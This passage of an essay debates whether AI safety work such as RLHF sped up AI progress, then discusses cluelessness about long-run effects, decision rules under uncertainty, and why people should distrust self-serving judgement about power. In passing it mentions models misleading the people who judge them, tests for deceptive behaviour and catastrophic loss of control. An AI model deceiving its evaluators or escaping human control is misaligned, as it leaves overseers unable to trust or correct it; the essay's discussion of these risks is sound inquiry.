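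Defenders of the argument replied to Ngo that investment would have surged whenever the race began, and more steeply if it had begun later. They also said he was measuring the wrong thing, because the argument concerns how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, not when it reaches that point. Ngo had pointed out that many safety researchers now expect AI systems to improve their own software rapidly without more chips. The defenders answered that even this would go more slowly if fewer chips existed when it started. One reader objected that this self-improvement now looks likely to start just as the supply of chips is growing fastest, in which case the earlier acceleration came at almost the worst possible time.

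The argument is coherent, but it holds only if progress in AI has little effect on the supply of chips. That was easier to believe before ChatGPT. One reader who had found the argument extremely convincing said that recent events counted against it.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano still thinks he was right to work on RLHF. He argues that most fields advance by solving real problems one at a time, and that few people will listen to a warning about how RLHF might fail if nobody has tried it. Researchers who built it found out where it fails, learned to turn proposals into working systems, and could create realistic examples of models that mislead the people judging them. A safety community that avoided anything useful to AI companies might have to avoid engineering altogether, and would then struggle to put its own ideas into practice.

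He also thinks it's unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will turn the public against new ones. And he thinks research on RLHF is good only if it addresses a failure that matters, not simply because people call it alignment.

Christiano guesses that between 2017 and 2020 he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He admits there is room for debate.

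Part of his case is that somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano notes that Schulman's team built ChatGPT and thinks it would have done so, or made something equally good, without his earlier work. But this reduces the credit as well as the blame. Suppose he brought RLHF forward by D months, and each month of having it early does b units of good and h units of harm. His net effect is

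V = D × (b − h)

A smaller D shrinks the effect but can't turn harm into good. Habryka says that in the two years before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF told him that the method wouldn't do much for commercial products and that it might well not happen without them. That meant claiming full credit for the benefits while discounting the harm. Christiano's possible answer is that the benefits and the harm needn't depend on the same thing. If safety researchers hadn't developed RLHF, commercial teams might have produced equally good chatbots just as soon, but safety researchers would have understood the method less well.

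Others involved are less sure than Christiano. Irving, who later left the industry for the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that work inside the companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for this work were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI as a member of its non-profit board and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable, but believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly. A critic who had also been at OpenAI replied that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including both of them, to act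 with too little integrity.

In the same discussion, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, though he disputed a critic's account of its effects. The agreement may help explain why he said little after he left, but not why he said nothing critical in public before then. In his new position, unlike his old one, he will not have to rely on persuasion alone, because an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general lets the committee halt the release of a model. If he and his colleagues never use that power, Ngo's criticism will look stronger.

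### Ordinary failure

Ngo used the word "pessimization" before his 2026 essay, and an earlier reply, *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, argues that the word adds nothing to more familiar explanations. Campaigners take on powerful opponents and often lose. In some fields one large mistake can outweigh years of good work, as may have happened when environmentalists opposed nuclear power. Opportunists also borrow the language of any popular cause, and some businessmen may have talked about AI safety only to raise money. Any movement will look scandalous if critics compare the damage with what a flawless movement would have done.

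The reply proposes comparing the movement with whatever would have replaced it. If nobody had worried about AI safety, the people most interested in advanced AI would probably have been enthusiasts who hardly noticed the danger, so AI might have arrived a little later but with far less preparation. A reader of Ngo's later essay similarly argued that Google, Facebook and many universities would have carried on working on AI, but no company executives would have warned the public about extinction. Campaigners for a pause now quote those warnings to legislators.

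Ngo partly agreed with the earlier reply. He accepted that the word "pessimization" could demoralise people who try something difficult and fail, and that campaigners might end up just accusing one another of it. He hopes to describe the mechanisms behind pessimization more precisely, and said that if he can't, this should count against the idea.

Ordinary failure explains some of the record better than the rest. Honest mistakes should fall on both sides, with some people building too much and others holding back too much. Ngo's examples mostly fall on the side that brought money and influence, as one would expect if people were deceiving themselves. But selection could produce the same pattern. Jan Kulveit, who works with a small research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several ways to get more out of language models and published none. The group then had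 trouble keeping staff and raising money. People who build things become well known and hire others, while few people hear about those who hold back. A field could therefore end up with leaders who favoured building even if none of them had reasoned dishonestly.

### Did the safety work help?

Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told Ngo that he would have made the same choices in Christiano's place, so if those choices did harm, he should change his own career. But he wasn't convinced that they had. He wrote that today's AI systems sometimes cause trouble but could do much more damage than they do. They usually write out something like their reasoning in words that people can read, and they can help with research that is hard to score automatically. He thinks earlier safety work and the choice to build AI from language models both deserve part of the credit.

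Ngo agreed that many things have gone better than people expected, but put most of this down to luck. Marks accepted that luck played a part and that the arguments about overhangs look weak in retrospect. Although he works at Anthropic, he also said that helping one's favourite AI company go faster is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world.

Ngo changed his mind on some points too. A reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the harshest critics of AI companies, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF at the time for measuring how badly the method breaks down when a model is optimized too strongly for the reward model's score. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. He also withdrew a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale, after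 readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed it for about six months.

These concessions weaken the claim that the harm was predictable. They have less bearing on his complaint about public silence, which doesn't depend on whether the work turned out well.

### What would settle it

Judging whether safety researchers made things worse requires knowing what would have happened without them. Some parts of that question are easier to answer than others.

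| What one would need to know | How far anyone could find out |
|---|---|
| How much RLHF added to ChatGPT's appeal | Fairly well, by letting people compare the same model with and without it, though nobody can repeat the public's first reaction |
| When another company would have released something similar | Partly, from records of what Google, Meta and others had built and why they held it back |
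| How much ChatGPT increased investment | Partly, from budgets and plans before and after its release |
| How much the early work made later models safer | Partly, by training models without the methods it produced |
| Who would have led the field otherwise, and how carefully | Hardly at all |
| Whether people would have used extra time well | Hardly at all |

Estimates of how much safety work sped up AI vary widely. Christiano thinks he brought powerful AI forward by a few days, while one of Ngo's readers guessed that the whole safety movement had brought it forward by two to four years at most. Both could be true, since the first is for one person and the second for a movement, but nobody has shown how to get from one to the other. Even if people agreed on the number of months, they would still disagree about how much those months mattered.

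One reader objected that the people Ngo criticises mostly accept that speeding up AI is bad if nothing else changes, but think other benefits outweighed the harm, so Ngo can't show that they failed by their own standards without weighing those benefits. Ngo answered that he was mainly accusing them of rationalising. That charge is easier to check, because one can compare what researchers predicted in posts, emails and papers before ChatGPT with what they said afterwards. Habryka's recollections would be a good place to start, since he says some of the arguments he recalls took place online. Ngo wants people to state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, which would make such checks easier in future.

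The effect of founding Anthropic also depends on what the company does next. Another reader described its creation as a bet that its future good actions would outweigh the harm of speeding up AI. The bet may succeed if Anthropic's leaders stop when stopping prevents a disaster, but it will have failed if they decide then that a less careful rival gives them no choice but to continue.

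## Acting when the long-run effects cannot be estimated

Paul Christiano and Richard Ngo still disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm, although both watched it develop. A safety researcher choosing a job has a harder task, because she has to judge work she hasn't done yet, and some of its largest effects may come long after her death.

### Risk, uncertainty and cluelessness

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk, because he knows the probabilities but not where the ball will land. The researcher faces uncertainty about whether a thief will steal her findings, because she has no reliable figure for the chance of a theft. She may still be confident that the chance is small enough to make publishing worthwhile. She is clueless if she has no reasonable basis for saying whether all the effects of publishing, from next week to the distant future, are good or bad overall.

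### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people are clueless about the long-run effects of almost everything they do, and that consequentialism therefore can't guide them. *The Cluelessness Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

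Trivial acts can have equally large effects. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), imagines stopping on the way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both reach places at slightly different times than they otherwise would have, which delays or hurries other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, does different things and has different children.

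According to Greaves, these effects don't fade with time, and the good ones don't cancel out the bad. The number of people affected grows with each generation, and random effects rarely cancel exactly. If helping the woman is worth +1 and has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, their total will on average be about 80 away from zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800 away. The chance that helping her makes the world better overall is therefore barely above 50%.

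Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler changed who was born afterwards on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist can hardly know whether he acted wrongly. But everyone knows that he did, so consequentialism must be false. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, answers that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world outside their minds.

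A more direct answer uses expected value. Greaves says that for every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out in the calculation, even though the actual effects won't, leaving the foreseeable benefit of helping her. The same reasoning counts against Hitler's actions, because he could foresee that they would cause millions of deaths.

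Lenman objected that this answer relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, the chance that it's red seems to be one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule, but she thinks some limited version must be true, since people rely on one whenever they use medical trials to estimate whether a treatment works.

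Lenman also thought that, compared with such huge unknown effects, saving one life could give a consequentialist only a very weak reason to act. In a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the strength of the reason depends on "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean".

### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's "simple cluelessness" and thinks they are harmless. She takes "complex cluelessness" more seriously. It arises when someone has reasons to think that one act will tend to have much better long-run effects than another, has different reasons to think the opposite, and can't tell how to weigh them against each other.

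Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Charity evaluators have ranked it highly because it saves children from malaria. But saving children also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care may also make governments less likely to provide it themselves. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

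The researcher's test for deceptive behaviour raises the same problem. It could help regulators catch a dangerous model, or it could miss the deception and reassure them about a model they should have stopped. She has some evidence for each possibility but no agreed way to compare them.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The boundary is certainly blurred, since helping the old woman might also encourage bystanders to be kind. But there are serious arguments that some AI safety work tends to make later centuries worse, and there are none that helping people across roads does.

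Greaves isn't sure how much complex cluelessness should bother anyone. People are in the same position when they choose a job or a degree course, or decide whether to have children, and most of them live with it. We would think something was wrong with someone who couldn't make a decision whenever the arguments were inconclusive. Perhaps altruists worry too much, or perhaps their discomfort has another cause.

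### A range of probabilities

A person in this position could make her best estimate and act on it. Greaves thinks this may be right in the end, but Andreas Mogensen calls it naive, according to Lewis (2023) in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. Greaves and Mogensen both explore the alternative of imprecise credences, where a person holds a set of probabilities when the evidence doesn't single one out.

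Suppose an AI policy will do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, and the researcher can say only that its chance of helping, p, lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected value of supporting it is

1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000(2p − 1)

which is −200 at one end of the range and +200 at the other. Abstaining is worth zero. Acting is better on some of the probabilities she accepts and abstaining is better on others, so neither is favoured. Greaves considers three rules for such cases.

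| Rule | When an act is permissible | Supporting the policy or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No single alternative is better on every probability in the set | Both permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative is better on any probability in the set | Neither permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely, if the act is best on every probability; definitely not, if it is best on none | Indeterminate for both |

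Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. She objects that the liberal rule makes them look like a donkey's choice between two equal piles of hay, which should worry nobody. But the cases differ in how a small bonus affects them. If the researcher knew that supporting the policy and abstaining were equally good, a bonus of 10 units for supporting it would settle the matter. Given the researcher's actual range of probabilities, the same bonus only moves the expected value to between −190 and +210, which leaves the choice unsettled.

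In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies the liberal rule, which he calls the maximality rule, to charity. He argues that many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend, because the indirect effects of our actions matter so much and are so hard to assess. By the same reasoning, the researcher may either take the job or refuse it.

Critics of imprecise credences can ask how she sets the ends of the range. If her range runs from 0.51 to 0.7, the liberal rule requires her to support the policy, but if it runs from 0.49 to 0.7, she may also abstain. She is no better at choosing between 0.49 and 0.51 as the lower end than at choosing a single probability. Lewis's title suggests that she instead has a single, fragile estimate, which she expects to change a lot once she learns more.

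### How thin a margin can be

If the researcher settles on one probability, a small error in it can still reverse her answer. With 1,000 units at stake either way, a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing harm give an expected value of +20. If her wish to see herself as helpful has raised her estimate by two points, the true expected value is −20. The experiments on how people judge themselves found errors much larger than two points.

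Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, doubts that his own odds of doing good are even as high as 51%. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, quotes him as saying, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49," by which he means closer to even. He thinks people will always tend to overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and that the odds will look more even as they learn of more considerations. He still calls AI safety a great cause and works on it. If his chance of doing good is 50.5%, the expected value is +10, but if that figure is too high by one percentage point, the expected value is −10.

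Karnofsky points out that most work on AI has some effect on policy, which easily goes wrong. Even alignment research affects policy, because officials will respond to how solvable the problem looks. He has also heard many stories of people who did good safety work but may have done more harm than good by annoying somebody important.

Schmied lists several ways AI safety work could backfire besides speeding up AI. It could make authoritarian rule more likely by concentrating control of AI, or make misuse more likely by spreading control more widely. Campaigners may turn people against their own cause. Work that keeps AI under human control could help a human tyrant who is worse than the AI would have been. It could also make AI systems hostile to the people controlling them, or harm the systems if their welfare matters morally. Poor safety research can make people feel safer than they are,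 and the field may become less honest as it grows. Readers added that the focus on AI could draw attention away from other threats to humanity, and that delaying AI might delay great benefits.

A list like this shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is. Schmied thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, and says he could easily change his mind.

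The size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability. Effective altruists often argue that the distribution of projects' impact has a "heavy tail" of extreme successes, which do many times more good than typical projects. In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo and Alexandra Oprea argued that it probably has a heavy tail of extreme failures too. One of their reasons is that someone who takes on an important project may keep out a more competent person who would otherwise have noticed the need. If the first person fails where the second would have succeeded, the loss is as large as the success would have been.

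Kokotajlo and Oprea conclude that a type of project can do harm on balance even when nearly every example does good. Imagine 100 projects, of which 98 are worth +1 each, one is worth +1,000 and one is worth −1,500. The total is −402. A funder who judged such projects by the best of them would be badly wrong, and anyone who stopped the worst one would do more good than all the others together. But if the worst one were worth −500, the total would be +598. Kokotajlo and Oprea give good reasons to expect some extreme failures, but these reasons don't show that the failures outweigh the successes.

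Christiano thinks people in AI safety usually overestimate the risk that their work will do harm. When someone asked him how his research might turn out to have been bad for the world, he said he might have crowded out better researchers, persuaded people of things that weren't true, lent respectability to irresponsible projects, or brought dangerous AI closer. But he argued that changing the world a lot usually takes great effort, so people who seriously try to do good are much more likely to achieve nothing than to cause a disaster by accident.

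Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher has a 30% chance of doing 1,000 units of good, a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm and a 60% chance of having no effect. Her expected value is +200. Removing the chance of harm would raise it to +300, but converting half the chance of no effect into a chance of doing good would raise it to +500. If Christiano is right about the proportions, she should worry more about having no effect than about doing harm.

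Christiano makes an exception for people who seek political power or try to undermine other people's plans, and he sympathises with extreme caution in fields such as biosecurity. He also accepts that about half of all well-meant acts probably make the world worse in the end, but this is simple cluelessness, which doesn't change an act's expected value. Somebody replied that if safety researchers understand AI better than the rest of the field, they could also speed up AI progress out of proportion to their numbers. On Christiano's view, the researcher has less reason to worry about a narrow technical post than about a job lobbying governments.

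### The Paralysis Argument

Cluelessness may look like a problem only for people who judge acts by their results. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that it's worse for people who believe in a special duty not to do harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost anything a person does changes who will be born, and so causes a great many harms and benefits that she can't foresee.
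2. She has no reason to expect the benefits to outweigh the harms.
3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm, and stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. If she does almost nothing, she merely allows most of what happens.

So she should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen compare everyday life to rolling a pair of magic dice. You earn $1 for each roll, but half the possible results save a stranger's life and the other half kill someone. If killing counts twice as heavily as saving, each roll is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the dollar hardly changes this. Driving to the shops to buy milk is like rolling the dice many times for a small benefit.

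They think the conclusion that a person should sit still until she starves is absurd, and that people who accept the third premise must find a way to avoid it.

Lenman would ignore effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate the effects we may ignore from the ones we may not. A limit that let you ignore a small chance that a button will kill one person would also let you ignore the same chance that it will kill a million. Nor can we dismiss future harms just because other people will commit them, since an arms dealer who sells to a brutal dictator shares in the killing even though soldiers will do it.

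Another reply is that nobody can complain about the drive to the shops, because it was as likely to help any given person as to harm her. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the case of an automatic ambulance that won't brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to the deaths of several patients on board. They think it would be wrong for a town to buy one, even though it would improve everyone's chances of survival. But the example isn't a close match. Towns buy ordinary ambulances even though these sometimes kill pedestrians, so the objection must be to a machine that runs over someone it has detected and could avoid, which isn't what happens when somebody drives to the shops.

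The fourth premise is also open to doubt. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have killed her by keeping still. Staying at home for the rest of your life would also change who is born. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't certain the argument favours immobility, but they suspect that if it doesn't, it would require something nearly as bad, such as never making plans.

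Their preferred answer is to work for the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The intended benefits may then be large enough to justify the unforeseeable harms. As *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* explains, people who believe in a duty not to harm can permit a harm when the benefit is large enough relative to the harm. This answer is very demanding, because it permits only actions that serve the long-term future.

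It also requires more confidence than the researcher has. If harm counts double and the stakes are equal, a project with probability p of helping is worthwhile only if

p − 2(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above two thirds. Her range for the AI policy ended at 0.6. She can escape paralysis this way only if she isn't clueless about her long-term work.

### Effects nobody has thought of

All these calculations leave out effects that the researcher has never imagined, a problem that Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about cluelessness, calls unawareness. The researcher can't list these effects or give them probabilities, but she can be fairly sure that there are many of them.

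In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that a rational person need not have a definite estimate or act as if she had one. If our estimates of long-run effects should be very indeterminate, he writes, we may have no reason to think that most projects are good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation.

DiGiovanni objects to extrapolating from known effects to unknown ones because the effects we know about are a tiny and biased sample. Suppose the researcher can think of 14 good effects of her work and six bad ones, and takes this as a sign that most of the others are good too. If she notices good effects twice as easily as bad ones, she should estimate that only about 54% of all the effects are good. If she notices them three times as easily, the figure falls to about 44%. Someone who spends her days reading about catastrophes might instead notice bad effects more easily.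 The researcher doesn't know the size of her bias, and may not know its direction, so she can't correct for it.

Schmied thinks we know more than DiGiovanni allows. One example they argued about was the possibility that our world is a computer simulation. Schmied could easily imagine motives that would make a good outcome here good or neutral for whoever runs the simulation, but found it hard to imagine motives that would make it bad. DiGiovanni replied that we have no grounds for guessing the motives of alien minds. Schmied found the idea of unawareness interesting but wasn't persuaded, and said explaining why would take time.

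DiGiovanni's point seems strong for alien minds but weaker for the next few years of AI policy, because people have seen similar laws and technologies. But AI may soon create conditions without close precedent, as the people most worried about it say.

### What the researcher could do

The researcher could act on the effects she can foresee. Chappell defends this for simple cluelessness because unknown effects give no reason to change one's mind until someone shows that they favour one side. Joanna Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), adds that there are good statistical reasons to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. On this approach, the researcher should accept the job if her work would probably make models safer for the people who use them over the next few years. A reader told Chappell that this doesn't solve complex cluelessness, in which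 the important effects point both ways. The researcher would also have to admit that she is giving special weight to what happens soon, because someone who cared only about the total good over all time couldn't ignore later effects.

She could instead keep her options open while she learns more. If the policy is equally likely to gain or lose 1,000 units, adopting it now has an expected value of zero. Suppose a year's trial would give the right answer 60% of the time. The trial would favour the policy half the time, and the policy would then have an expected value of 200, so waiting for the result is worth 100 before subtracting any harm from the delay. The same reasoning favours a job she can leave over one that is hard to leave, and it counts against publishing a method that nobody could withdraw. But a developer may release its next model while she waits, and no trial will show her what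 happens in a thousand years.

Some writers on deep uncertainty recommend hedging, which means choosing a combination of projects that looks good on many views. Schmied's list suggests an example. If the main danger is that criminals will get hold of powerful models, helping companies guard them might be worth +200, but if the main danger is that a few people will control AI, it might be worth −100. Work on independent oversight of the companies might be worth −100 in the first case and +200 in the second. Either project alone could do harm, but the two together are worth +100 in both cases. The researcher could therefore take the security job and support stronger oversight in her own time. The result depends on which views she counts, and both projects might look harmful on a view she hasn't considered. But hedging makes her less dependent on one estimate that she may have biased in her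 own favour.

Lenman proposed giving up the "quite futile project of promoting good long-term results" and living with virtue, dignity and respect for others. For the researcher, this means being honest about the company's models, keeping her promises and refusing to help endanger people without their consent. She can usually tell whether she is lying without knowing whether her work will help anyone in a century.

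Chappell objects that unforeseeable effects still matter. He imagines a box that will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one, and nobody knows which. A decent person would badly want to find out, whereas Lenman thinks we shouldn't ordinarily treat such effects as a moral concern. The researcher can accept Chappell's point and still follow Lenman's duties, as long as she keeps looking for evidence about where her work leads. Those duties may rule out a job that requires her to mislead regulators, but they leave her free to take either of two honest offers.

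## Rules and outside checks for people who distrust their own judgement

The researcher can follow Lenman's duties only if she notices when she is about to break one, and the experiments on self-deception suggest that people often don't notice. If she suspects that she misses such moments too, she has to decide how much to discount her conclusions, and whether to let a rule or another person overrule them.

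### Doubt as a response to evidence

Suppose she comes to think the company should let her decide which models it releases. She then learns that most people who have held such a post worried less about their employer's models than outsiders did. This gives her a reason to distrust her thinking about the models, though it has no bearing on whether they are safe. Philosophers call such evidence "higher-order". David Christensen, one of the first to study it closely, told the online magazine 3:16 AM that he now defines it as evidence that bears on his view of a claim by bearing on how reliable his thinking about that claim is.

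Because moral self-doubt is a response to evidence of this kind, it should grow or shrink as the evidence does. Humility is a habit of not overrating oneself, which a person can have without knowing of any particular fault. Scrupulosity is a fear of doing wrong that evidence doesn't relieve, so a scrupulous researcher would keep worrying after ten honest outsiders had approved her decision. Indecision is a failure to choose, and someone who trusts her motives completely can still be indecisive if the arguments look evenly balanced.

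The usual example of higher-order evidence concerns a pilot. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot, Aisha, calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do such calculations at this height get the right answer only half the time. Ambition resembles hypoxia in that someone who reasons badly under its influence doesn't feel any different.

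### What a biased conclusion is worth

Before she considers her own merits, the researcher puts the chance that giving her more power would help at 0.2. If it would help, she will conclude that it would 95% of the time. If it wouldn't, she will still conclude that it would with probability f. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that she is right when she concludes that it would help:

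P = (0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × f)

| Effect of ambition on her judgement | f | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.70 |
| An even chance of no effect or of raising f to 60% | 35% | 0.40 |
| Raises f to 60% | 60% | 0.28 |
| Makes her approve of her own power whatever the facts | 95% | 0.20 |

In the last row, reaching her conclusion gives her no evidence for it, because she would reach it just as often if it were false. These figures are invented, and she can't measure f in herself. The experiments on power and self-deception give her a reason to put f above 10%, but not a specific value.

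Ambition reduces the reliability of the opposite conclusion much less. If she decides, against her own wishes, that more power would not help, the chance that she is wrong is about 1% without ambition and 3% with it. So she has more reason to trust a conclusion that disappoints her than one that pleases her.

A second opinion can correct much of the error. Suppose ambition has raised her f to 60%, and she asks a friend who has nothing to gain and whose f is 10%. If the friend independently agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises from 0.28 to 0.79. If the friend disagrees, it falls to 0.02. But if she asks a colleague who wants the same thing and makes the same mistakes, the chance stays at 0.28 when he agrees.

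### How far to give way

Christensen thinks Aisha should become less confident about her fuel, and that she must set her calculation aside when she decides how much less. Otherwise she could argue that she must be immune to hypoxia, since she reached the answer that the gauges support. A founder reasons the same way if he says that power can't have corrupted his judgement because his company really is the safest.

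Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects that the gauges still show enough fuel. People should believe what their evidence supports, so Christensen's view would require Aisha to break a rule of good reasoning. One could add an exception for people who have reason to doubt themselves, but those people could doubt whether they had applied the exception correctly, and would then need another. Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that such doubts shouldn't change what Aisha believes about the fuel. On this view, Aisha may believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't show it.

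Sophie Horowitz replies that this would let Aisha vouch for her own reliability. If she made many such flights and graded each calculation by her own later opinion, she would have a perfect record and conclude that hypoxia had never affected her. Companies can do the same by counting each release as a success because their own staff found no serious fault with it.

Christensen's principle also seems to give him a reason to doubt the principle itself, because able philosophers reject it. Perhaps he should then stop giving way to doubt. Adam Elga answers this problem by making an exception for the principle. Christensen thinks people should keep following it even while they doubt it.

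Miriam Schoenfield (2022) asks why, when we imagine setting a belief aside and find nothing else to support it, we sometimes abandon it and sometimes keep it. She argues that no reasoning aimed at truth can settle which to do. If she is right, Christensen's side can't explain why Aisha should abandon her belief about the fuel without also giving people a reason to abandon all their beliefs.

The researcher's evidence is also less personal than Aisha's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a witness who sees a suspect clearly and up close, then learns that witnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It isn't obvious how much this general fact should count against what the witness saw. The researcher has the same difficulty, because most of what she knows about ambition comes from experiments on students and strangers.

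She can act sensibly before philosophers settle this. Aisha can land at a nearer airport without deciding what to believe about her fuel, because a detour takes an hour and a mistake could kill her. But caution has a downside if the doubt is misplaced. A researcher who wrongly assumes that ambition affects her judgement will lower her confidence from 0.70 to 0.28 and refuse power that she would probably have used well.

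### Yudkowsky's argument for rules

Aisha has an altimeter, but nobody has an instrument that measures ambition. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends dealing with this by keeping certain rules whatever one's own calculations show. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People evolved to believe sincerely that they want power for everyone's good.
2. Once they have it, other evolved tendencies lead them to use it for themselves.
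3. So when it seems to someone that seizing power would be right, this is weak evidence that it would be.
4. People who know this should adopt a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the group, even when doing so would benefit the group.

He warns against a softer rule that covers only cases where seizing power "seems" beneficial, because an ambitious person would answer that in his case it really is beneficial.

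Yudkowsky considers the thought experiment in which you can save five people from a train only by pushing one person in front of it. Someone who accepts his argument could answer that people can never be as certain of the facts as the story requires. He thinks this is a dodge, because people can be forced to make such choices. But he still keeps to the ordinary prohibitions, and regards this as consequentialism applied to ways of thinking instead of single acts. He wouldn't extend them to a well-designed AI, which would have no evolved tendency to be corrupted by power. One reader replied that the people programming it would be corruptible.

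He also imagines minds with the opposite fault, which exaggerate the harm they do to others whenever they help themselves. They would need a rule allowing them to help themselves even when it seemed harmful, or they would stop breathing for fear of using up somebody else's oxygen. A scrupulous researcher is a little like them. If she has turned down three good jobs because of harms she couldn't name, she might do better with a rule to accept the next one unless she can name a harm.

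Yudkowsky offers a plausible story about evolution, with little evidence for it. But his conclusion needs only the premise that people's judgement gets worse when they stand to gain power, and the experiments on power give that premise some support.

### Hare's two levels

Yudkowsky's first commenter pointed out that philosophers such as R. M. Hare had already discussed the idea at length. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, a person follows fairly simple principles she learned early and feels strongly about, such as not lying. At the critical level, she works out which principles would have the best results if people accepted them, and what to do when they conflict. An "archangel" who knew everything and had no bias in his own favour could think critically all the time. Real people lack the time, knowledge and impartiality to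 do this, so they should mostly follow their intuitive principles.

Hare, a utilitarian, and Yudkowsky both defend firm rules on the basis of their results, but they differ over when to stop trusting them. Hare would let a person think critically if rules conflict or a case is very unusual, preferably when she is calm. Yudkowsky distrusts even calm thinking if it leads the thinker to conclude that she should be in charge. Research on motivated reasoning supports Yudkowsky here, since it found that ability gives people little protection against it.

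Bernard Williams objected to Hare that nobody can keep the two levels apart. A person who truly feels that lying is wrong can't also regard the feeling as a device for producing good results. In practice, if the researcher keeps her rule only because it usually works, she will be tempted to drop it the first time she is sure it won't.

### Three objections to relying on rules

Rules give the wrong answer in true exceptions. In July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the government. Most people now think they were right, although they broke rules against murder and seizing power.

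The Bayesian figures can be used to estimate roughly how much a person loses by following a strict rule. Suppose that taking power is worth +10 when it helps and −10 when it doesn't. If ambition has no effect on a person, following her own conclusions is worth 1.9 − 0.8 = +1.1 on average. If ambition raises her f to 60%, it is worth 1.9 − 4.8 = −2.9. Following a rule against taking power is worth zero, so it leaves the first person 1.1 worse off and the second 2.9 better off. Following the rule and following her own conclusions are worth the same when f is about 24%.

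If the good that power might do is more than about 2.5 times the possible harm, even the ambitious person does better by trusting herself, but she has to estimate that ratio with the same biased judgement. The German officers who plotted against Hitler had better reason than most to trust their judgement, because people with nothing to gain could also see what he was doing, and the plotters knew that they would probably die. A founder has much less reason to trust his judgement when making an exception to the rule would also make him very rich.

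Another objection is that people's ambition can influence which rules they adopt. A founder might sincerely adopt strict rules against lying and theft, but none about how fast to build. Old rules offer some protection, since the people who developed them had no stake in his company. Effective altruists who condemned Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2022 cited Yudkowsky's essay, and the rule against fraud was clear in his case. But no traditional rule covers how many safety tests a model must pass, so somebody has to write new rules, and so far the companies have written most of them.

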